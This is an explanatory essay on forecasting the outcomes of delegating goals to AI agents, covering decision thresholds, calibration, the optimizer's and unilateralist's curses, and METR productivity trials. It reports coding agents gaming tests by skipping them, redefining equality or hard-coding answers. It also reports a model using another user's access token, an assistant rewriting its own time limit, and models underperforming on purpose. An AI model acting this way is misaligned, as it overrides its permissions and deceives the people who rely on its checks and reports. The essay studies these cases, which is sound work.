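# Forecasting outcomes when goals are delegated to advanced AI systems

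## Delegating a goal, and what a forecast of the result must cover

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal and chooses and carries out its own steps towards it, such as running programs, editing files, browsing websites and sending messages. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, count a system as an agent if it can sense its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal. Whoever gives an agent a goal gives up the choice of steps, and so has to predict which steps it will take and where they will lead. An outcome forecast is that prediction, stated before the agent starts as a probability, rate or range that events can prove wrong.

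A software developer has a program that fails its tests. The tests are small programs that each run a piece of the main program and check the answer. The developer tells a coding agent to make the failing tests pass, and goes to lunch.

The agent may find and repair the fault, or it may leave the fault alone and change the tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints from Reddit, including one about an agent that was given exactly this instruction and marked the failing tests to be skipped. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports subtler methods. Models rewrote the meaning of "equals" so that every comparison came out true, and wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

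The agent may also do something nobody asked for because it lacks access to something it needs. The AI developer Anthropic described such a case from its own offices in the February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to submit a code change to the hosting service GitHub, but the model had no login. Without asking for one, it searched the internal system, found an access token that it recognised as another user's, and used it.

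A changed test doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of code changes) included changes to test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Much of this is presumably routine maintenance. Sometimes the original test was wrong, so the developer back from lunch has to check what changed and why.

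### The terms

Delegation means letting an AI system, the agent, choose the actions it takes to pursue a goal. The developer is the principal, the person or organisation that gives the agent the goal and bears the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work. Mittal and colleagues add that the agent always gets some discretion over method, because people give instructions in ordinary language that leaves most of it unspecified.

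"All tests pass" is a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what the principal wants, in this case a program that works. The gap between the two is easy to underestimate. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that unit tests confirm that a program behaves as expected, but do not prove that incorrect code would fail them. It proposes breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and checking whether any test fails. This makes passing the tests a better proxy, though a program could still pass them and not work. The check matters most when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and then judges the tests.

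Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its principal wants. Economists have long studied the human version, the principal-agent problem, in which someone hires a person whose motives differ from their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly chosen target can produce much the same result. They also concede that models have strategically underperformed on tests in recent experiments.

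### How a language model becomes an agent

Forecasting is hard largely because nobody writes the agent's goals into it line by line. Developers first train a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which gives the model wide knowledge but no particular task. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a version in which the scores come from a model of human judgements. For programming, the score can come from tests like the developer's. Finally, engineers connect the model to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the output as new text, and the cycle repeats without a person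 in between.

The cycle can now repeat for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes actions that unfold over hours, days or even weeks. Users have also become more willing to delegate. Mittal and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of interactions with the coding agent Claude Code in which people delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

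### Ability, aims and situations

A forecast for the developer's request has to cover three separate matters.

The most familiar part of the forecast is the agent's ability, such as whether it can find a particular fault given the language and size of the code base. Test scores on similar problems give a reasonable first estimate.

A forecast must also cover the agent's aims, or what it will actually pursue. An agent that can repair the code can usually skip the tests too, and the developer cannot determine which it will do from any measurement of its skill.

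Finally, a forecast must cover the situations that the agent's actions will lead to. An hour into the run, the agent may encounter a missing login, a broken tool or a test that no correct program could pass, and what it encounters depends partly on what it did earlier. Gabriel and colleagues mention an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code that imposed it, instead of finishing the task in time. Someone who forecast only how much the assistant could do in the time allowed would have overlooked that it could edit the file containing the limit.

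These three interact, and Anthropic's measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, since succeeded by later models, illustrate how much. On a set of difficult coding problems where earlier models had often cheated, Anthropic's main classifier found cheating in 0% of cases. On problems that staff had made impossible to solve, the rate was 50%, and it fell to 23% when the instructions told the model not to hard-code answers and to report an unreasonable task. The model therefore has no single cheating rate, and a developer who wants to forecast one for a particular use needs to know how many requests have no honest solution. If the 0% and 50% rates carry over from the laboratory and one request in ten has no honest solution, the forecast is 0.1 × 50%, or 5% of requests. If only one in a hundred has none, the forecast is 0.5%.

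Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Some shift is always present, and OpenAI concedes that its test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

Greater capability doesn't reliably improve the outcome, either. A less capable model than Claude Opus 4.6 would not have found the stray token and would have had to stop.

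### Two ways for the aim to go wrong

Specification gaming is satisfying the stated target in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to stop tests from failing might skip them and leave the program broken. This is usually called reward hacking when the target is a training reward or a test score. Ngo and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a mismatch between the reward function's scores and its designer's actual preferences, which the system then exploits.

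Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions, even though the training signal was correct. Suppose that every test was correct throughout the same agent's training, the test files were locked, and reviewers rejected any repair that wasn't genuine. The reward was then correct, but two goals fit that training equally well, "make the program work" and "get rid of the failures", because repairing the code was the only way to achieve either. If training happened to instil the goal of getting rid of failures, the agent will skilfully edit the tests when it works for the developer, whose test files are not locked.

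Goal misgeneralisation differs from incompetence in new conditions, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralisation. An agent that flounders in an unfamiliar programming language has only the second problem. The two problems need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues argue that a better model of how the world works should reduce floundering, but can make things worse in an agent that plans towards the wrong goal, because the agent then pursues that goal more efficiently.

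A forecaster needs to know the conditions under which each failure can appear. Specification gaming can appear without any change in conditions. The developer could copy the project to an isolated machine, give the agent the same instruction fifty times and count the skipped tests. If the agent skips tests often, these runs will show it. No number of runs with locked files would reveal the misgeneralised goal, because both goals lead to the same actions when the files are locked. To find it, someone has to think of a condition under which the goals lead to different actions, then create that condition by unlocking the files or planting a wrong test. Experimenters have deliberately produced both failures.

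In deployment, it is harder to tell whether a faulty reward taught an agent to skip tests or a correct reward left open whether to run them. The skipped test looks the same either way, and the company that built the model holds the training records that might settle the question. A principal can often manage without knowing the cause, but needs some idea of which conditions the evidence comes from.

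### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He imagined a learning machine in command of a nuclear war. Its builders would have to train it on war games because it could not learn from real wars. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win "on points". Wiener also gave the more everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because the factory has made huge numbers of bottles that no one will buy.

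Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers often repeat this line without his condition, which was that the machine's users cannot effectively interfere once it has started, because its action is too fast and too irrevocable. If a principal can watch the machine, stop it and undo what it has done, a wrong purpose is a nuisance. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly list reversibility and the ease of checking a result among the features that should determine how freely anyone delegates a task. For example, the developer can restore an edited test from yesterday's copy, but the use of a colleague's token on an outside service is harder to undo.

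People also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents and found that the failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. This is a reason to put effort into the prediction rather than count on catching mistakes afterwards.

### How to judge a forecast

A forecast that there is a 10% chance the agent will skip, delete or alter a correct test can be shown to be wrong, at least over a series of cases, whereas no outcome could contradict a forecast that "the agent might misbehave". Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently.

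The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines the two. Write *p* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose the developer makes five delegations and forecasts, for each, the chance that the agent tampers with a correct test:

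| Delegation | Forecast (*p*) | Outcome (*o*) | (*p* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.16, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.032. A colleague who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated on these cases, since two in five did go wrong, but gets a worse score of 0.24, and the forecasts don't help in deciding which jobs to hand over. Someone who says 60% for A, B and C and 95% for D and E separates the good cases from the bad perfectly but still scores 0.217, because 60% is far too high for the jobs that went well.

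Confident mistakes worsen the score a lot. If the agent had also tampered with the tests in delegation B, that row would have contributed 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the developer's score would have been 0.192 instead of 0.032. Five cases are too few to establish anyone's calibration.

One difficulty peculiar to this subject is finding out how often each kind of failure happens. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit posts, 1.9% involved an agent that passed the check without achieving what the user wanted. That figure is a share of the complaints people chose to post, not a rate per delegation. Memory is also an unreliable guide, because how often their survey participants recalled each kind of failure unprompted bore no relation to how many recognised it from experience after reading an example. Tampering that nobody notices is recorded as zero, which makes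 optimistic forecasts look more accurate than they are.

The other difficulty is that the Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for ignoring rare events. Suppose that one delegation in a thousand ends in a serious breach. A forecaster who always puts the chance at zero scores 0.001000 on average, and one who correctly says 0.1% scores 0.000999. If a breach would cause the principal large losses, the difference between those forecasts could determine whether to delegate at all, because that decision depends on the severity of a failure as well as its probability.

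## How a forecast changes the decision to delegate

Suppose that a job brings the principal a gain of *B* if the agent does it properly and a loss of *L* if the agent fails, and that leaving the job undone brings nothing. If the chance of failure is *p*, delegating is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. The principal should delegate when this is positive, which happens when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

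Suppose the principal gains 10 if the delegation succeeds and loses 990 if it fails, in whatever unit the principal cares about. The threshold is then a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of failure. The average value of delegating is 10 − 1,000*p*, so each percentage point of risk lowers it by 10. A principal who forecasts a 0.5% chance of failure expects to gain 5 and delegates. If the true chance is 2%, each delegation loses 10 on average.

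A forecasting error matters only if it puts the principal on the wrong side of the threshold for delegating. Someone who puts the risk of failure at 4% when it is really 9% is off by five percentage points but declines either way. The threshold depends on the stakes. If the principal could undo most of the harm, so that a failure meant a loss of 90 instead of 990, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%, and delegating at a true risk of 2% would gain 8 on average. This arithmetic supports Tomašev and colleagues' advice to delegate reversible tasks more freely. It also shows the harm in ignoring rare disasters, which the Brier score barely penalizes. If a breach happens once in a thousand delegations and causes a loss of 99,990, a forecaster who always puts the chance at zero will recommend delegating, at an average loss of 90 each time.

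The alternative to delegating is often for the principal to do the job, and the principal may fail too. Suppose the principal would fail 3% of the time, success is worth 1,000 more than failure, and delegating saves effort worth 10 whether or not the job succeeds. Delegating is then better as long as the agent fails less than 4% of the time. Research on "learning to defer", in which a model decides which cases to pass to an expert, involves the same comparison from the model's side. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty about a case is not enough reason to pass it on, because the decision should also depend on how bad an error would be and whether the expert would do better.

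### Why calibration is not enough

Under the same 1% threshold, half of all proposals might carry a 0.2% risk and the other half 3.8%. A forecaster who says 2% every time would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of the proposals would fail. A principal who relied on this forecaster would decline every proposal and so gain nothing.

A forecaster who can tell safe proposals from risky ones is far more useful. The principal delegates the safe half, gaining 8 on average from each, and declines the risky half, which would have lost 28 each on average. The average gain over all proposals is 4. The two forecasters' Brier scores are 0.0196 and 0.0193, so a principal who compared only those scores might well judge the forecasters equally good.

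The better forecaster could even be badly calibrated. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1.5% are at most half the true figures but lead to the same decisions. Forecasts of 1.5% and 5% separate the proposals just as well, but the principal would again decline everything because 1.5% is above the threshold. To gain here, the principal needs forecasts that discriminate between the proposals and are calibrated well enough near the threshold to put each proposal on the correct side of it.

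With the same numbers, a test that sorted safe proposals from risky ones would be worth up to 4 per proposal. If it cost 5, the principal would do better to skip the test and decline everything. Even perfect foresight about which individual jobs would fail would be worth only 9.8 per proposal.

### Accuracy, values and reach

The threshold rule takes *p* as given and treats all failures alike. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines the factors behind *p*. In its framework, the worth of delegating depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the problems and options available to it. These correspond roughly to the ability, aims and situations a forecast has to cover. The principal is uncertain about all three and has to weigh them together.

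Reach is the least familiar of the three. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate it with a principal, Alice, an agent, Bob, and some boxes. Each box holds one of several payoffs, and anyone who gets to a box can open it and receive the payoff or leave it shut and receive nothing. Alice can get to three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and one would lose money, so she leaves it shut. Her average over the three is 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can get to two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. His average over the five is 1.90, so Alice should let him act for her.

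She should still delegate to Bob if he keeps 1 for himself each time, which leaves her 0.90. Taking a cut makes Bob mildly misaligned, but people hire financial advisers on these terms. Reach can also count against delegation. An agent with more options may get into situations that the principal would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. If those situations were bad enough, even a perfectly aligned agent could leave its principal worse off.

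### Trusting an agent with every decision

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains how good an agent that shares the principal's values would have to be for the principal to let it make whatever decision comes up. The paper compares this kind of deference to giving someone power of attorney.

Their condition is called total trust. Let *X* be any uncertain quantity, such as the profit from an investment, and let *t* be any number. The principal totally trusts the agent if

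E[*X* | the agent's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*

where E stands for the principal's own expectation. In words, on learning that the agent's estimate is at least *t*, the principal would also expect at least *t*. Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal prefers to hand over every possible decision if, and only if, this holds for every *X* and every *t*.

A simple example shows what the condition rules out. Suppose the world is in one of two states, which the principal thinks are equally likely, and a bet pays 1 for naming the right state and −1 for naming the wrong one. Betting alone, the principal has an expected payoff of 0. An agent that always gives the true state a probability of 80% or more will always bet correctly, so delegating to it is worth 1. An agent that always gives the true state 20% is as confident as one that gives it 80%, but it always bets wrong, so delegating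 to it is worth −1. The principal can't tell these agents apart by their confidence alone, and needs some evidence that an agent tends to be right when it is confident.

A principal can trust an agent's probability for every yes-or-no event and still expect to lose by letting the agent choose, because choices also depend on how much each outcome pays. In an example found by Dorst and colleagues, the principal would follow the agent's confidence about any single event. The agent can take a bet that pays 29 in one state and loses 3 or 13 in the two others. The principal gives these states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so it expects the bet to lose 0.26 on average. The agent has three possible sets of opinions, and under each of them it expects a profit and takes the bet.

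Dorst and colleagues show that total trust in an agent amounts to expecting its estimates to be more accurate than one's own on any reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this link between trust and accuracy from single quantities to measures of accuracy over all quantities together.

The argument so far assumes that the principal and the agent share values. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption and prove a less favorable result. If the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and wants, the principal will be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent prefers one action to another whenever the principal would then prefer it. They call this condition near-perfect alignment.

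The proof starts from a single pair of actions where the informed principal prefers the first and the agent prefers the second. Someone can then construct a decision that offers only those two actions, adjusted so that they give the same result in every case except the one where the disagreement arises. The agent picks the second action, which leaves the principal worse off, so the principal should not have delegated that decision. The paper states that this construction requires a wide range of possible actions, including conditional ones such as "do this if it rains and otherwise do that", and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values.

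The need for such constructed decisions also limits what the theorem can show in practice, since nobody delegates every decision that could be constructed. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. A ticket pays 1 if it rains, and the principal, who thinks rain is 50% likely, doesn't yet know its price. The agent puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it will rain and at 40% on days when it won't, so its forecasts are much too close to 50% but always on the correct side. If the price is 0.50, the principal's expected gain from deciding alone is zero. The agent would buy only on days when it will rain, so the expected gain from delegating is 0.25. Delegating does at least as well as deciding alone at every price.

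The principal and the agent would still disagree about some tickets. At a price of 0.90, a principal who heard the agent say 60% would know that rain was coming and want to buy, while the agent would refuse. The principal is no worse off, because without the agent's help they would have refused too. This example involves different probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to different values. Their effect on a given kind of task depends on how often they change a choice within that task and how much the principal loses from each change.

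### A worked example with a misaligned agent

Herrmann and colleagues work through a case in which accuracy and misalignment have opposite effects on the decision to delegate. A box holds −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. Alice gets what is inside if she opens it and nothing if she doesn't. The average is 2, so on her own she always opens it.

Bob has an advantage because he first looks into another box and learns one value that Alice's box does not hold. But his preferences may differ from hers. Opening the box is worth either 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less, with equal chances. The table shows his choices in both cases and, for comparison, those of a Bob who shares her preferences.

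| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob shares Alice's values | Opening worth 4 more to Bob | Opening worth 3 less to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves shut | opens | leaves shut |
| **Alice's average payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

Alice can get 2.00 alone. A Bob who shares her values is worth 2.33 to her, so his information adds a third of a unit. The eager Bob opens the box every time, as she would have done, and wastes what he knows. The reluctant Bob turns down a box that is worth opening. A misaligned Bob is worth 1.92 on average over the two shifts, slightly less than Alice gets alone.

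Alice doesn't know whether Bob shares her values. If *q* is her probability that he does, delegating is worth 2.33*q* + 1.92(1 − *q*), compared with 2.00 if she doesn't delegate. She should therefore delegate if *q* is at least about 20%. Bob can be worth hiring even if he is probably misaligned, because in this task a misaligned Bob lowers the value of her outcome by only 0.08, while an aligned Bob's information raises it by 0.33.

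She could also try to learn his values before deciding. Knowing them would be worth 0.07 to her at *q* = 20%, 0.04 at 50%, where she would delegate anyway, and nothing at 100%. As with the threshold rule, evidence is most valuable to a principal who is nearly undecided.

The published scores for this example do not match the paper's state-by-state table. Herrmann and colleagues score a decision-maker by subtracting gains from losses, so lower is better, and give Alice −2.00 and Bob −0.92. Bob's gains in the table add up to 43/12, but the sum in the text leaves out a 3 and an 8 and gives 32/12. Including them changes Bob's score to −1.83. The conference version that Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) published under the same title repeats the error. Alice still does better alone, as they concluded, but by a much smaller margin, so the printed scores greatly overstate the harm from Bob's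 misalignment. The table also counts a bad box left shut as a gain, while the paper's formal definition of gain does not. Neither problem affects the plain payoffs above.

Alice could also ask Bob what he saw and then decide for herself, an option the example leaves out. If he answers truthfully, this is worth 2.33 to her, whatever his values. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a similar general policy, in which a person weighs an AI system's output as one reason among others and does not let it replace their own judgement. One drawback is that Alice has to make the decision, when much of the appeal of an agent is that she wouldn't have to. Another is that she has to believe Bob's answer, and an eager Bob who has just seen the 8 has a motive to say that he saw the 3.

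### The best-looking option

A principal usually compares several agents, or several ways of using one, and picks the option with the best forecast. The chosen option's forecast then tends to be too optimistic, even if every forecast was unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). High estimates come partly from merit and partly from lucky errors, so picking the highest selects for both.

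Write *V* for an option's true value and *V̂* for the estimate of it. If *i* is the option with the highest estimate, then

E[*V̂ᵢ* − *Vᵢ*] ≥ 0

and the difference is the principal's average disappointment. Suppose that three options all have a true value of zero, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, and the principal who acts on it gets zero. With 30 options the figure is about 2.

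The effect shrinks when one option really is better, but more slowly than the original 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulations. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the principal picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported. So a principal can usually choose the best option and still expect too much from it.

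For delegation, this matters most when agents' failure rates are near the highest rate the stakes allow. Suppose a principal tests ten agents on 100 tasks each, and each agent has a true failure rate of 2%, twice the allowed rate. Any one agent has a 13% chance of completing its tasks without a failure (0.98¹⁰⁰), but there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will do so, leaving the principal with an agent that has a perfect record but is too dangerous to use.

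The correction is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the principal had reason to expect beforehand. If true values vary around a mean *m* with variance *τ*², and the errors have variance *σ*², the corrected estimate is

*m* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*V̂* − *m*)

The fraction in brackets is near 1 for precise estimates and near 0 for very noisy ones. If *m* is 0 and both variances are 1, the best of three estimates averages 1.20, while the true value behind it averages 0.60. The formula halves the estimate, so the average disappointment is zero.

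If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order, only whether the best one is good enough. If some are noisier than others, it can change the order as well. For example, one agent's estimate of 2.0 from a rough trial (*σ* = 2) falls to 0.40, while another's estimate of 1.2 from a careful trial (*σ* = 0.5) falls only to 0.96. For the ten agents, a principal whose earlier experience is equivalent to two failures in 100 trials should add the new record of no failures in 100 trials. The total is two failures in 200 trials, so the forecast is 1%, exactly at the threshold, rather than zero.

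All of this depends on having sensible prior expectations. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the whole set of options helps to show how much true values vary. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) apply a similar correction to online experiments, where companies often use the same data to choose a change to a website and to report how well it worked. Much of their work aims to make the results less sensitive to the choice of prior. A principal with a new kind of agent has few comparable cases to learn a prior from. Where possible, testing the chosen agent again on fresh tasks would be safer, because the second test had no part in the selection.

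### When any one of several actors can go ahead

A similar bias arises when several principals each make one decision. Suppose that five companies could each give an agent control of something that many people depend on, and that doing so would be a mistake. Each studies the matter honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. If *N* actors decide independently, and each has a chance *p* of this error, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

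1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For five companies at 10% this is 41%. The most optimistic of the five decides for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It requires only that actors make errors in judgement and have the power to act alone, so it can occur even when they are unselfish and have no general tendency to optimism. The effect reverses when any one actor can veto a project. The most pessimistic actor then decides, so good projects happen too rarely.

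A principal in this position can correct for it without talking to anyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) give the method in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and borrow it from auctions, where a sensible bidder allows for the fact that the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. The principal should ask what the project is worth on the assumption that everyone else has looked at it and declined:

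P(*V* | deciding) = P(deciding | *V*) × P(*V*) / P(deciding)

Here an actor "decides" the outcome when it is the only one whose estimate was high enough to go ahead. In the paper's standard case, where true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

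The paper acknowledges that few people could do this calculation for a real project, and it suggests simpler remedies, such as sharing information, deferring to existing laws and institutions, or voting. A majority vote among the five companies would approve the mistake 0.9% of the time, compared with a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead when each decides alone. These figures assume that the companies' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance that at least one goes ahead then falls towards 10%, but a vote no longer helps, because the majority is wrong whenever any company is.

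The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that conformity also stops good projects. They note that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a case where a vote among his peers would probably have reached the wrong decision. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this point. In the model, if each of five actors has only a 30% chance of recognising a good project, the project will be launched 83% of the time when any of them can act alone, but only 16% of the time when a majority must approve it.

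Whether it is worse to miss a good project or to go ahead with a bad one depends on the stakes. If a project would either gain 10 or lose 10, there is a strong case for acting unilaterally. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, it is worth missing most of the good projects to avoid a few of the bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues also suspect that the historical record makes unilateral action look better than it is, because people remember its successes better than its failures.

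Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already contain the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, even if that is optimistic, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangerous ones. Armstrong considers the curse serious where no later check exists, as with tail risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three. This suggests that a company with an agent to deploy should ask who would catch the mistake if its own forecast were too low.

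### What the model leaves out

Herrmann and colleagues model both principal and agent as ideal reasoners, who have consistent preferences, hold exact probabilities and always choose the option with the highest expected value. They acknowledge that systems built on neural networks may not fit this model, and that their preferences may vary with context. They argue that the idealised results still set a lower bound on the alignment that delegation requires. If broad delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when both parties are rational and easy to understand, it can hardly require less when the agent is opaque.

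That seems right for the result about delegating everything, but less so for the encouraging results about single tasks. Alice's 20% threshold assumes that Bob's values stay the same from one box to the next. Claude Opus 4.6's cheating rate varied so much with the kind of problem that a principal could not make this assumption about it and would need a separate probability for each kind.

The threshold is hard to set because a principal rarely knows the loss *L*. When the loss is uncertain, the formula should use its average, which a rare but very large loss can dominate. Suppose that 99% of failures cause a loss of 90 and the remaining 1% cause a loss of a million. A principal who thinks of the typical failure will use a threshold of 10%, but the average loss is about 10,000, so the right threshold is about 0.1%. If there is no limit to how bad a failure could be, the average may be infinite,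 and then no risk above zero is low enough to justify delegating under the rule. The rule is a poor guide in that case, because leaving the job to people may carry some risk of the same disaster.

Principals can cap *L*, for instance by limiting what the agent can spend or which systems it can access. This is often more practical than improving the forecast, because showing that an agent has no access to the payments system is easier than showing that it would misuse such access less than once in a thousand times. Armstrong adds that estimates of extreme risks are based on little data and depend heavily on the choice of model. Different actors will therefore reach very different conclusions, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

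The model describes a single decision, but many principals delegate repeatedly and can learn from the results. Herrmann and colleagues treat repeated delegation as a bandit problem, in which a player learns by trial which of several slot machines pays best. They simulated a simple strategy that favours whichever option could still plausibly turn out best. It settled on the right choice between delegating and acting alone as long as payoffs didn't vary too much.

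Rare, large losses make payoffs vary widely. With a gain of 10, a loss of 990 and a true risk of 2%, a principal has a 55% chance of seeing 30 successes in a row, and each success will make the next delegation look safer. The first failure cancels the gains from 99 successes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A developer deciding whether to release a powerful model may get only one trial, and has to rely on a forecast made beforehand.

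## Software developers who misjudged what AI help would bring

In a careful test in 2025, software developers who used AI tools misjudged even the direction of the tools' effect. These developers have a much easier forecasting problem than a company about to release a powerful model, because they hand over small pieces of work many times a week and see each result within hours.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

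Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

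METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. The table scales all the figures to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | 76 | −24% |
| **Measured** | **119** | **+19%** |
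| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 | −20% |

The developers could tell long jobs from short ones, since their forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6. But they misjudged what AI would change, and their opinion barely changed after dozens of hours of using it.

### What slowed them down

Since the developers could always ignore the tools, a useless tool should hardly have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as one of the causes of the slowdown. Developers who thought AI was saving them time kept using it when it wasn't. In the decision model, this error put them on the wrong side of the threshold and added about 23 minutes to a two-hour job.

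METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear on the other ten. The five were the developers' over-optimism, their deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to the code it produced. The evidence against the six included the fact that the slowdown was similar under different ways of measuring time. Becker and colleagues call the analysis of causes speculative, because splitting 246 jobs into smaller groups leaves few in each.

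They also warn against generalising the result to other settings. It doesn't rule out large time savings on new projects, or for people working in code they don't know.

### Why experience did not correct the forecast

In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, why the developers still believed AI had sped them up. Rush replied that the study does not fully answer that question.

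Developers probably misjudged the effect of AI partly because they never do the same job twice. A developer who finishes in two hours with AI never sees how long the job would have taken without it. The slowdown was measured from times the developers reported themselves, but each had times for only about 15 jobs, of very different lengths. For the whole trial, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. With a sixteenth of the data, one developer's interval would be roughly four times as wide, which is too wide to distinguish a slowdown from a speed-up.

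Developers may also have mistaken lower effort for greater speed. In screen recordings, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If people judge time partly by effort, two hours of easier work will seem shorter, though METR did not test this directly.

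### The follow-up with newer tools

The 2025 slowdown was measured with tools that have since been superseded. METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results are hard to use. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

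The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the jobs that the coin flip assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a job had taken.

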